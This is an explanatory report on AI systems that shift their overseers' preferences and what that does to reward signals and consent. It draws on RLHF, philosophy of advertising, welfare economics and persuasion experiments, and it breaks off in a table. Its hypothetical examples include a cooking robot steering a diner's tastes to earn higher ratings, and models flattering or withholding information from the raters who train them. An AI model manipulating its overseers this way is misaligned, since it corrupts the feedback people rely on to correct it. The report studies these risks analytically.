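# AI systems that change their overseers' preferences, and what this does to reward and consent

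## Overseers, rewards and preferences that can change

Many AI systems learn how to behave from human judgements. Paid workers compare a chatbot's answers, users press a thumbs-up button, viewers finish one video and abandon another, and engineers turn these reactions into a signal that trains the system. The people whose judgements train, correct or direct an AI system are its overseers. A system can change what its overseers want, because a chatbot talks with the people who grade it and a video site may choose what its viewers watch for years. Most training methods are based on the assumption that overseers have settled preferences, which the system only has to discover and satisfy. If the system changes those preferences, the overseers' judgements partly reflect its own earlier behaviour, and it becomes unclear what the judgements can still be used for.

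The problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Related problems arose earlier in other fields. Economists have long argued over advertising that creates the desires the advertised products then satisfy, and doctors sometimes offer treatments that change what a patient values.

### Rewards and policies

A thermostat is enough to explain the vocabulary. In the example that Lambert (2025) gives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a thermostat has to learn by trial and error to keep a room near 70°F. It registers the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and then receives a reward, which is just a number: 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target, 0 if it is not. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. The rule by which the thermostat picks its next action is its policy, and "heater on below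 70°, otherwise off" would be a decent one. At the start the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Training then adjusts the policy, bit by bit, towards whatever brings in more reward over time. In symbols, training searches for the policy π that maximises

E_π [ Σ_t γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) ],

which is the expected sum of the rewards r for taking action a_t in state s_t. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less.

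A thermostat can change a room's temperature by turning on the heater, but it cannot change its reward function, so the target stays at 70°. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems with rewards, developed around such cases, in which a given action in a given state always earns the same reward. Human preferences, however, drift constantly, as Lambert notes.

Developers of language models ask people to judge answers because no instrument measures whether an answer is good. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. First, developers take a model that can only continue a text and train it on examples of questions and answers until it answers questions. Next, people compare two or more answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices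 to score any answer. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Current models also learn from other sources, since developers can often check mathematics and code automatically and other AI models now supply some of the feedback. But Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though outsiders do not know the exact mix of feedback.

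### Scoring what the AI did, inferring what the person wants

The phrase "assigning a reward" has two meanings. In reward scoring, an overseer rates what the AI did, and training pushes the AI towards higher ratings. In reward inference, the AI or its designers attribute a reward function to a person based on what that person does or says.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, made more or less in line with the reward function the person has in mind. If r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that option c stands for, the chance that the person picks c is proportional to exp(β · r(c)), where β is large for a careful chooser and zero for someone who picks at random. The robot can then use Bayes' rule to treat each choice as evidence about r. If someone rushes over and switches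 the robot off instead of leaving it alone, the robot should conclude that whatever it was about to do had a very low reward. Even a neat row of shoes by the front door is evidence, since someone took the trouble to arrange them.

Jeon and colleagues also treat praise as evidence, taking a "+1" from a person to mean that they liked what the robot did at least as much as what they had expected it to do. A system can therefore use a thumbs-up as a score to increase or as evidence of what the person wants. RLHF does both. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the method assumes people's choices roughly maximise some reward function, and tries to infer that function from the choices. RLHF then uses the resulting reward model to score the system's outputs.

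An AI system that influences its overseer's preferences can distort both the ratings used to train it and what designers infer about what that person wants. For example, a household robot cooks dinner for someone who much prefers pizza to lasagne, but the robot is bad at pizza. Over some weeks, it occasionally remarks that pizza is unhealthy and that everybody eats lasagne these days. The diner gradually loses the taste for pizza, orders lasagne, and rates every dinner five out of five. The ratings rose without any improvement in the cooking, and training will reinforce whatever came before them, including the remarks. The problem with the inference is harder to notice. A designer who reads the order history will conclude that this person loves lasagne, which is now true, and will see no reason to fix the pizza. The history doesn't show that the preference came from the robot. Every rating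 was sincere and every order was a real choice, so a search for dishonest feedback would find nothing.

### What exactly changes

In the lasagne story, the remarks may have changed the diner's beliefs (pizza is bad for you), preferences (lasagne tastes better now), or preferences about their own preferences (I want to be someone who eats sensibly). Or they may have changed none of these, and the diner gives five stars because complaining to such an eager cook feels rude.

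People most easily confuse preferences with beliefs. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes mental states that describe the world, such as beliefs, from those that aim to bring something about in it, such as preferences. A rough test is to correct the facts and see whether the person's choice changes back. If the diner learns that the lasagne is no healthier than the pizza and goes straight back to pizza, the remarks had changed a belief. The test is imperfect because a taste that began with a mistake can outlive it.

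Suppose a guest doubts a strange recipe, tries it out of politeness and loves it. This is mostly a change of belief, because the guest always wanted a good dinner and has learned that this dish is one. If, after many such dinners, the guest also comes to enjoy a bitterness they used to dislike, their preferences have changed, though not in a worrying way. Now suppose a recommender system shows a viewer only extreme political content. The viewer may pick up false beliefs, for instance about how common such opinions are, and may start to see centrist news as biased. They may also come to want different things from politics. Both the guest and the viewer end up happier with what the machine offers them, so their satisfaction cannot be used to judge which of the two changes was acceptable.

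Researchers disagree about whether to build the distinction between beliefs and preferences into their models. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) combines everything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions, into a single "cognitive state", which the AI's actions can alter. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses separate belief and preference states, which both evolve together with the outside world. The single state is simpler and is enough to show that ratings can shift. It is less useful for permitting teaching while forbidding brainwashing, because it treats correcting an error and implanting a desire as the same kind of change. Separate states have a drawback too, since an AI can't observe either one directly and has to infer both from the same behaviour.

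Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who have racist instincts and wish they did not. They add that people also care about how their preferences come about, and may object to a desire that someone planted in them subliminally even if they find nothing wrong with the desire itself. In this report, "meta-preference" covers both. An example from Carroll and colleagues shows why meta-preferences need separate treatment. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Her original instruction was about which of her later wishes should count, so it is a meta-preference, and it gives the assistant some reason to hesitate. But if the assistant has spent the interval soothing her worries until she no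 longer minds being someone who gives in, it has changed the standard by which she would have judged other changes to her preferences, and she may approve of them all in retrospect.

Ratings can also change while the raters' underlying preferences stay the same. Carroll and colleagues list flattery, an authoritative manner and hiding information among the ways a language model could win over the people who compare its answers. There is experimental evidence that stated preferences can be shifted like this, although the influence came from researchers and not from an AI. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short trips by a vehicle in a simple game. Each move subtracted a point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added fifty. People can judge such a trip by the points it has collected so far or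 by how close its decisions came to the best possible ones, and the two standards sometimes favour different trips. The researchers tried to steer people towards one standard or the other without changing the payoffs. When they displayed the relevant quantity on the screen, or trained people to use it, the stated preferences closely followed the chosen standard. Rewording the question alone had a significant effect only for some standards in some settings.

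An overseer's change of mind does not prove that an AI caused it, because people's answers also change without any influence. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same six cases in every session. Among the 404 participants who gave valid responses in at least three sessions, answers to an identical case changed between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the case was hard. Some participants seemed to simplify their way of deciding over the sessions, while others seemed erratic. Any claim of influence therefore needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues compare what happens to a person's evaluations under the AI with how they would have developed had the AI done nothing, which is the inaction baseline. Influence in this sense is a neutral term that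 covers changes for the better as well as for the worse.

There is now little doubt that AI systems can have such effects. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) collects some of the evidence. In a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy issues. Costello and colleagues found that brief conversations with an AI weakened people's conspiracy beliefs by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. The conspiracy result concerns beliefs, and a view on policy mixes belief with preference, so these findings are stronger evidence of influence in general than of preference change in the strict sense.

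### Two questions, and why a ban on influence does not answer them

Does a reward still guide an AI correctly if the AI changed the preferences of the person who gave it? Can that person consent to having their preferences changed?

Whether a person agreed to have their preferences changed is a separate question from what their approval afterwards measures. A patient may freely choose therapy in order to want different things, but their contentment afterwards may be a poor measure of whether the therapy was good, because the therapy helped produce that contentment. If a robot changes a diner's tastes without permission, the diner's five-star rating may still accurately report how much they now enjoy lasagne.

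Forbidding AI systems to influence people's preferences would avoid both questions, but it would also rule out a service people often want. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main value may lie in changing the user. Human institutions also change preferences on purpose. Kanwal and Tran cite moral education, which aims to make children care about fairness, and public health campaigns against smoking. They also review evidence that choosing an option can by itself make people value it more, mainly when their initial preference was weak. If so, even an assistant that only offers a menu of options may change its user's preferences, and Kanwal and Tran call the prevention of all AI influence "an implausible goal".

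An AI that tried to keep everyone's values as it found them would not be neutral. Tomašev and colleagues model a population in which each person has a personal assistant with a somewhat outdated picture of their values. At every step, the assistant pulls the user's values towards that picture by α(M − V), where V is the user's present values, M is the assistant's picture of them, and α is the strength of the pull. When circumstances change and people would do better to adapt, a strong constant pull holds them back, a condition known as value lock-in. The pull is an assumption of the model and has not been measured in a real assistant. Still, the model illustrates how an instruction to leave people as they are can lead an AI to influence them, since their values would have changed without it.

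A total ban on AI systems changing their overseers' preferences would be easy to state, but the same rule would stop a cook from serving a doubtful guest a strange dish that the guest might come to like. A partial ban would have to distinguish legitimate changes in preferences from illegitimate ones, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do that.

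## Advertising that creates the wants it satisfies

Much of the argument over which changes of preference are legitimate has been about advertising. For example, a company advertises hair dye, and some people who had never thought about their grey hair begin to mind it, buy the dye, and are pleased. People disagree about whether the customers' pleasure shows that the company did them any good.

### Galbraith's argument and Hayek's reply

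Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of the book *The Affluent Society*, attacked the belief that rich countries always need to produce more. The argument has four steps:

1. People defend ever more production by pointing to how urgently consumers want the products.
2. A want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it.
3. In a rich society, production creates more and more of the wants. Some of this happens through imitation, since one household's new car becomes the neighbour's wish. Producers do the rest on purpose, through advertising and salesmanship.
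4. The urgency of such wants therefore cannot justify the production that created them.

Galbraith imagines a man whom demons torment every morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. He has every reason to find some. But if he raised the demons himself, and every shirt makes them more demanding, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith objects to wants that come from the process of satisfying them, not to odd or frivolous wants in themselves. He concludes only that economists can no longer assume people are better off at a higher level of production, because the higher level may just bring more wants to satisfy.

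The evidence for the third step is fairly thin. Galbraith points to the size of advertising budgets, about 110 billion dollars in 1987 according to a later edition, though he grants that not all of this is spent on creating wants. The budgets show that firms expect advertising to be profitable, but it could also be profitable by moving customers from one brand to another. Galbraith also argues that wants that respond to advertising can't be very urgent, because a hungry man doesn't need to be told about food. But this only shows that such wants are less urgent than hunger, and so are most things people care about.

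Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that people would not have most of their wants if nobody produced the goods that satisfy them, but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. The only innate wants are probably those for food, shelter and sex. People learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. Nobody wanted novels before there were novels, so Galbraith's second step would make a taste for Jane Austen as unimportant as a taste for a new detergent. Schools also try to give children a taste for literature, and if the second step were right, poetry would have no value for anyone who learned to like it from a teacher.

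Hayek also thought that Galbraith's wording blurred the difference between influencing wants and determining them. Every producer tries to shape consumers' tastes, he argued, but so do its rivals, and the example of other consumers has more influence than any producer. The consumer still chooses among all the offers. Hayek concedes that if a producer really could determine what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". His reply therefore depends on competition between influences, which someone who takes most of their advice from a single AI system might not have.

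Hayek seems right about the second step, so Galbraith's argument fails as he states it. But Hayek's example of literature shows only that a created want can be worth satisfying, which is compatible with a weaker version of Galbraith's point. Galbraith describes a charitable citizen who collects money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians to keep the beds full. The injured pedestrians all need beds and benefit from them, but nobody would count their recoveries as the doctor's contribution to the town. The doctor and the poetry teacher both create the need they then serve, so a test that distinguishes them has to depend on something other than whether the need came from outside.

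### Two philosophers and a bottle of hair dye

Philosophers looked for such a test in autonomy, meaning roughly that a person's desires and decisions are their own. Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, applied four tests of autonomy to advertising and concluded that it can fail each of them but seldom does. Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, applied the same four tests and reached the opposite conclusion about "persuasive" advertising, which covers subliminal messages, suggestive images and constant repetition.

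Both discuss Grecian Formula 16, a product that darkens grey hair. Crisp invents an advertisement for it in which someone uses the dye and then appears in a position of authority, surrounded by admiring members of the opposite sex. Suppose a viewer named Tom sees it, buys a bottle, and explains that he wants to look young again.

For Arrington, Tom's desire is his own if he endorses it, that is, if he wants to have it. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who called wants about one's own desires second-order desires. Kleptomaniacs who want to be rid of the urge to steal do not endorse it, so in this sense the urge is not their own. Tom is glad to want the dye. He buys it again every month without regret, and Arrington regards such repeat purchases as the most vivid evidence of endorsement.

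Crisp keeps the test but adds a second-order desire that Arrington left out: most people strongly want not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. Theatre audiences do have a good reason, since they come to be affected by the actors, including by body language they don't consciously notice. Tom has no such reason to welcome what the advertisers did. If he found out that the admirers had persuaded him, he might still crave the dye, but he would no longer accept the craving as his own. His monthly purchases don't prove anything, because he would also make them if the manipulation had worked extremely well.

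The two also disagree about what makes Tom's choice rational. Arrington requires relevant information, and what is relevant depends on what Tom already wants. If he wants to feel younger, the fact that the dye will make him feel younger is relevant, and the feeling is real even though it exists only in his head. Products that fail to deliver the promised feeling lose repeat customers. Crisp also requires that other people did not induce the desire against Tom's will and without his knowledge. He adds that dyeing his hair is unlikely to win Tom a promotion, so part of the advertisement's promise is deceptive, whatever one thinks about autonomy.

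Arrington's remaining tests concern freedom and control. Tom chooses freely if he has a reason that he thinks justifies the purchase, and he acts voluntarily if a good reason against buying would have stopped him. Someone who buys a sports car knowing that the family will go hungry fails, but Tom passes. The advertiser controls Tom only if he intends to bring about every condition the purchase needs. A brainwasher does this, whereas a teacher leaves something to the student's own interests. The makers of the dye relied on a wish for youth that Tom already had, so by Arrington's standard they influenced him but did not control him.

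Crisp challenges these two tests with the example of an evil genius who plants electrodes in someone's brain. The electrodes link the victim's desire for power to dancing a jig, and the victim dances, sincerely believing that this is because dancing is fun. The victim has a reason in mind and the genius has relied on a desire the victim already had, so by Arrington's standards the dance would be free and uncontrolled, which is hard to believe. Crisp proposes instead that one person controls another by causing them to act for reasons that they could not accept as good. Students can learn that they hold a belief because of their schooling and still hold it, whereas victims of brainwashing could not keep their beliefs after learning how they came to hold them.

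The electrode example is a serious objection to Arrington's account of freedom and control. His first test has a similar weakness, since an influence strong enough to change what Tom wants might also change what he endorses. But Crisp's own position has two weak points, one of them factual. Crisp assumes that unconscious desires for power and sex drive the purchase and leave Tom no real decision. The main support for this is a story about a New Jersey cinema that supposedly sold more ice cream after flashing invisible advertisements on the screen. The story is poor evidence, though it still works as a thought experiment. If the admirers only got Tom's attention and he then thought the purchase over, Crisp's argument fails.

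The other weak point is how Crisp treats people who don't object to being manipulated. If someone explains to Tom exactly how the advertisement works and he says he doesn't mind, he should pass Crisp's test. But Crisp adds that people ought to object to manipulation, and that a failure to object may itself be evidence of "profound manipulation", so nothing Tom could say would clear the advertisement. The verdict then depends on a separate theory of what people ought to want, which Crisp asserts more than argues for. By contrast, a later paper, *Autonomy and manipulation* (2022), treats manipulation through advertising as justifiable where the person accepts the process by which the desire developed.

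### Whose tastes measure the gain

Economists have mostly left autonomy to philosophers and tried to add up gains and losses, but this is hard to do for advertising. Standard theory assumes consumers have fixed preferences and full information, and Bagwell (2003) observes in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* that such consumers would have no reason to respond to advertising. If advertising works by changing tastes, an economist has to decide whether to measure gains and losses by consumers' tastes before the advertising or after it.

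In a simple example, a single company sells hair dye that costs 2 a bottle to make. One customer represents the whole market and values each further bottle less than the one before, so to sell Q bottles (Q can be a fraction), the company must charge P = 10 − Q for each. Its profit is (P − 2) × Q, which peaks at 16 when it sells 4 bottles at 6 each. An advertisement then adds 2 to what the customer will pay for each bottle, so that P = 12 − Q. Profit now peaks at 25, before the cost of the advertisement, when the company sells 5 bottles at 7 each.

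The customer pays 7 for the fifth bottle. Judged by the customer's new tastes, that bottle is worth 7.5, halfway between 8 and 7, so the customer gains 0.5. Judged by the old tastes, it is worth 5.5, so the customer loses 1.5.

The same calculation works for all the bottles together, taking what they are worth to the customer and subtracting what the customer pays:

| Yardstick for the customer's gain | Before the advertisement | After it | Change |
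|---|---|---|---|
| Old tastes throughout | 8 | 2.5 | −5.5 |
| New tastes throughout | 16 | 12.5 | −3.5 |
| Old tastes before, new tastes after | 8 | 12.5 | +4.5 |

In the second row, the customer likes the dye more but ends up worse off, because someone with the new tastes would have been delighted to buy four bottles at the old price of 6. The third row judges the earlier purchase by the old tastes and the later one by the new tastes. A satisfaction survey would match this row, because customers judge each purchase by the tastes they have when they make it.

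Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, added the seller's profit to such sums and found that the market produces too much advertising even by the tastes the advertising created. In the example, the seller's revenue net of production costs rises by 9. Subtracting the customer's loss leaves a gain of 3.5 by the old tastes and 5.5 by the new, before the cost of the advertisement. If the advertisement costs 5, the campaign is a gain of 0.5 by the new tastes and a loss of 1.5 by the old. If it costs 7, the campaign is a loss by both, but the seller will run it because he still profits by 2.

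The seller's interest and the total come apart because of the four bottles that the customer was buying anyway. Their price has gone up by 1, which moves 4 from the customer to the seller and adds nothing to the sum of their gains. For a small campaign, the change in welfare is approximately

ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − Q₀ · ΔP,

where ΔΠ is the change in the seller's profit after paying for the advertising, Q₀ is the quantity sold before it, and ΔP is the rise in price. Bagwell derives this formula twice, once with the old tastes and once with the new, and it comes out the same.

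The verdict is the same under old and new tastes because they disagree only about the value of the extra sales, and a small campaign produces few of these and changes the value of each only slightly. Suppose the advertisement adds 0.2 to what the customer will pay, not 2. The seller then charges 6.1 and sells 4.1 bottles. The transfer from customers to the seller on the original four bottles is 0.4, a tenth of what it was, but the gap between the two measures of welfare shrinks to a hundredth, from 2 to 0.02. A profit-seeking company keeps adding small campaigns until the last one only just pays for itself. If this one costs 0.81, exactly what it earns the seller, then welfare falls by 0.415 measured by the old tastes and by 0.395 measured by the new. The company has advertised too much by either measure, so an economist can reach that conclusion without choosing between the tastes.

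In an earlier working paper, *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1976) reported that the case gets stronger when a few large firms compete, and stronger still when many firms sell slightly different products. But the result requires advertising to raise prices, and Bagwell finds the evidence for that mixed. Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, also objected that the proof fails when there is more than one consumer. Suppose Ann owns a bottle for which she would pay 6, and an advertisement raises what Ben would pay from 5 to 9. Judged by the new tastes, Ben should have had the bottle all along, and moving it from Ann to him produces a gain of 3. A calculation that treats the market as a single customer misses such gains.

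Bagwell describes an alternative approach that amounts to using the third row of the table. The customer's 4.5 and the seller's 9 then add up to a benefit of 13.5, so an advertisement that cost 10 would be good for society but too expensive for the seller, and the market would produce too little advertising. This approach makes sense if the advertisement tells new customers that the dye exists, or if it adds something that people enjoy, such as prestige. It is much harder to defend if the advertisement only changed the customer's tastes, because most of the improvement then comes from adding 2 to the value of four bottles that the customer already had, and being willing to pay more for something does not show that the customer gets more out of it.

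In one kind of case, it doesn't matter whether we judge welfare by the old preferences or the new ones. Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, models two parties who trade two goods, one of whom spends some of those goods on changing the other's preferences. The advertiser ends up consuming more of both. Since the total supply is fixed and the campaign has used some of it up, the other party ends up with less of both, and is therefore worse off by the old preferences, the new ones, or any others under which more is better. Steedman makes clear that this is a special case. It assumes, for example, that the advertiser wants more of both goods when richer. Otherwise, the other party could end up with more of one good, and the choice of preferences would matter again.

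### Holding tastes fixed

Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed to get rid of the problem by denying that tastes change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, they compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, they argue, economists should look for a change in prices, incomes or knowledge.

For advertising the trick is to suppose that people do not ultimately want products. They want things like prestige, which they make at home out of the products they buy. If x is the amount of the product and A the amount of advertising, a household produces

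Z = g(A) · x

units of prestige, and since x costs p per unit, a unit of prestige costs p / g(A). Say a necklace sells for 100 and gives its owner one unit of prestige. After a campaign it gives 1.25 units, so prestige now costs 80 a unit, and the household buys more of it for the same reason that it buys more apples when apples are cheap. The demand curve for necklaces has shifted, but the household's taste for prestige has stayed where it was.

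Stigler and Becker explain examples like Hayek's in a similar way. People who listen to a lot of good music come to want more of it, and on their theory this happens because they get better at listening. An hour of music yields more appreciation than it used to, so they need less time to get the same amount. This describes learning to like something difficult quite well, and it fits the reader of Jane Austen better than the idea of implanted desires does.

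Becker and Murphy's later theory, in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993), is simpler. It treats an advertisement as something people consume, like the product it advertises. The two are complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more attractive. *Accounting for Tastes*, a Chicago Booth article about the theory, quotes Murphy's comparison with films and popcorn, which also increase the appetite for each other, though nobody complains that popcorn distorts people's taste in films. The article also mentions a finding that supports the theory, that people paid more attention to advertisements for a car after they had bought it. This is hard to explain if advertisements only persuade, but natural if owning the car makes its advertisements more enjoyable.

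An advertisement can work this way even if it is unpleasant. Becker and Murphy think that many television and radio advertisements make people feel worse, by stirring up envy, anxiety or guilt, and that broadcasters offer the programmes as compensation. Suppose a woman's evening is worth 10 to her, and a face cream that costs 2 would add 1, so she doesn't buy it. Then she sees an advertisement that makes her feel old. Her evening is now worth 7 without the cream and 10 with it, so she buys it and is left with 8 after paying. Buying the cream made her 1 better off than not buying it, but she is still 2 worse off than if she hadn't seen the advertisement, even though her tastes never changed.

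The theory of fixed tastes is therefore not simply a defence of advertising, and Becker and Murphy conclude that there may be too much advertising or too little, depending on the circumstances. The theory does restore a single standard for measuring gains and losses before and after a campaign. But it has drawbacks, one of which is evident in Stigler and Becker's statement that the household "is made to believe-correctly or incorrectly" that it gets more from the product. If the belief is false, the household is paying for prestige it doesn't get. The economist no longer has to decide whose tastes to use, but has to find out whether what the advertisement led people to believe is true.

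The theory is also hard to test. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly and should be judged by its usefulness. Bagwell adds that its specific predictions often depend on assumptions about household production and utility that nobody can observe. When sales of a product rise after a campaign, one economist can attribute the rise to a new taste and another to a cheaper way of satisfying an old one, and the sales figures may not be enough to decide between them. Bagwell also questions whether people choose to consume advertising in the way they choose popcorn. A viewer who dislikes a commercial gets a programme in return for watching it, but a pedestrian gets nothing for looking at an advertisement on a passing bus.

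The biggest problem with this theory is that it leaves people no way to express a complaint about preference change. Someone who says "they made me into a person who cares about this" is, on this theory, mistaken about what happened. Stigler and Becker extend the theory to heroin. They call the addiction harmful, but only in the technical sense that using more now makes later euphoria harder to obtain, and they add that a user who foresaw all the consequences would be better off with the drug than if someone had prevented its use. That may be the right description of some choices, but it cannot account for a user who wishes they had never come to want heroin, which is the kind of case that led Arrington and Crisp to appeal to second-order desires.

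### A seller who can tailor every valuation

When Dixit and Norman wrote, an advertisement reached everybody in much the same form. Dai and Koh (2024), in *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, study a seller who can choose how much, if at all, to raise the amount each consumer is willing to pay. Their focus is targeted online advertising, and they include recommender systems and language models among its possible channels. The larger the increase in a consumer's valuation, the more it costs the seller.

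Their main example has consumers who each want one unit, with original valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a product that costs nothing to make. Without advertising, the best single price is 0.50, and half the consumers buy. If the seller can only raise everyone's valuation by the same amount, the price goes up to 4/7, or about 0.57. With individual tailoring it rises to about 0.82. A cost of 2(y − x)² per person reproduces these prices, and with it one can work out who gains:

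| | Price | Share who buy | Seller's profit after advertising costs | Consumers' gain by original valuations | Consumers' gain by new valuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advertising | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Same increase for everyone | 0.57 | 57% | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Tailored to suit the seller | 0.82 | 82% | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the seller picks a high price and finds people whose valuations fall short of it, here everyone between about 0.18 and 0.82. It raises each of their valuations to exactly 0.82, just enough to make them willing to buy, and spends nothing on anyone else. Tailoring doubles the company's profit because it no longer has to choose between a high price and many customers.

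Consumers lose in two ways. People who originally valued the product highly pay 0.82 instead of 0.50, and people who valued it at 0.30 now pay 0.82 as well. By their original valuations, consumers as a group would have done better to buy nothing. By their new valuations, they come out very slightly ahead, because nobody pays more than the product now seems worth to them. The middle row is perhaps more worrying for anyone who relies on satisfaction, because the consumers' gain falls by a third by their original valuations but rises by a third by their new ones.

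This seller comes closer than any real company of 1961 to meeting the condition in Hayek's concession. Dai and Koh make the strong assumptions that the seller knows every valuation, can move each one to a precise level, and has no competitor who might reverse the changes. Real advertisers can do some of this, though not well, and the example shows what happens as they improve.

The same power can also help consumers, at least on average. If the advertising aims to benefit consumers as judged by their original valuations, the best plan in the example raises every valuation between roughly 0.06 and 0.27 to 0.27. Nearly everyone will then buy at that price, and the seller earns as much as from charging half of them 0.50. The price drops to about 0.27, and consumers' total gain roughly doubles. The people whose valuations were raised are worse off, because they now pay 0.27 for something that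 was originally worth less to them. Others get the lower price only because the advertiser persuades these people to buy against their original interests.

Dai and Koh also let the advertiser decide how much consumers learn about whether the product suits them. A seller who controls both the information and the persuasion does best with what they call "no information and all hype". For an advertiser who wants to benefit consumers, judged by their original valuations, the best plan is partial information and no persuasion. In their model, a ban on targeting or a tax on advertising can reduce the harm, but leaves consumers no better off than they would be with no advertising. Rules that limit how finely a company may target people, and how far it may shift what they are willing to pay, can leave consumers better off than that, provided the regulator knows enough to set them.

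## How an AI that changes its overseer differs from an advertiser

Most countries regulate advertising without trying to stop it from changing what people want. If that is the right way to treat advertisers, it might also be the right way to treat an AI system that changes its overseer's preferences. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Advertising changes what people want.
2. Society permits this within limits.
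3. An AI system that changes its overseer's preferences is like an advertiser in every way that matters.
4. Such a system therefore calls for similar limits, and no stricter ones.

Whether AI should follow the same rules as advertisers depends almost entirely on whether the two are alike. Crisp would add that society gives advertisers too much freedom, but people who agree with him still have to treat like cases alike. If the two differ, that would not prove that AI needs stricter rules. An assistant that someone has asked for help may be more like a teacher, and society gives teachers more freedom to shape people than it gives advertisers.

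The limits on advertising mostly concern the advertiser's methods. In the European Union, Article 6 of the Electronic Commerce Directive requires online advertisements to make clear that they are advertisements and on whose behalf they appear. Article 26 of the Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to show who paid for an advertisement and the main reasons a particular user is seeing it. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive bans subliminal techniques in television and video advertising. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats an advertisement as deceptive if it misleads people about whether it is an advertisement. A company may persuade people to dislike their grey hair, provided they can recognise the advertising as such and its factual claims are true. Such light rules are easier to defend if advertising has only a weak influence, people recognise it,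 and competitors respond to it.

### How strong the influence is

Advertising has less effect than its reputation suggests. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated how television advertising affects the sales of 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. For the median brand, one per cent more advertising raised long-run sales by 0.014 per cent, so doubling its advertising would be expected to raise sales by about one per cent. For two thirds of the brands, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. More than 80 per cent of the brands would have made more money by advertising slightly less. On these figures, the large budgets that Galbraith cited are mainly evidence of how effective managers believe advertising is.

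Political advertising is no more effective. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements in 59 randomised experiments. The average effect on people's intended vote was 0.7 percentage points, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Kalla and Broockman (2018) concluded from 49 field experiments that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising in general elections is also zero. Before the 2020 election, Allcott and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political advertisements for six weeks from the feeds of some of their 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram users. They found no detectable effect on how people rated the candidates or whether they voted. Some advertisements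 may still have worked, since rival campaigns may partly cancel each other out and most of the presidential advertisements addressed the party's own supporters.

Experiments with conversational AI have found larger effects. In the largest experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models that tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved an average of 9.4 points further than those of a control group.

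*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved people by about 13 points. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. Eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, did not significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. It lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and typing speed.

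Much of the gap between the chatbot's 13 points and the campaign advertisement's 0.7 comes from the subject, so dividing one by the other would be misleading. People have firm opinions about presidential candidates, and chatbots also do worse on them. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that, in a study by Lin and colleagues, conversations with an AI moved support for a candidate by only 2 to 3 points out of 100. On less familiar policies, ordinary advertisements also do well. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) showed some participants a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by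 20.3. The chatbot was about one and a half times as persuasive, but it typically had seven turns and some 600 words to do it.

| Influence | Size of the study | Outcome | Effect soon after | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertising (Shapiro and colleagues) | 288 brands | Sales | About 1% more sales from doubling the advertising | Included in the estimate |
| Presidential advertisements (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck) | 59 experiments | Intended vote | 0.7 points, not distinguishable from zero | – |
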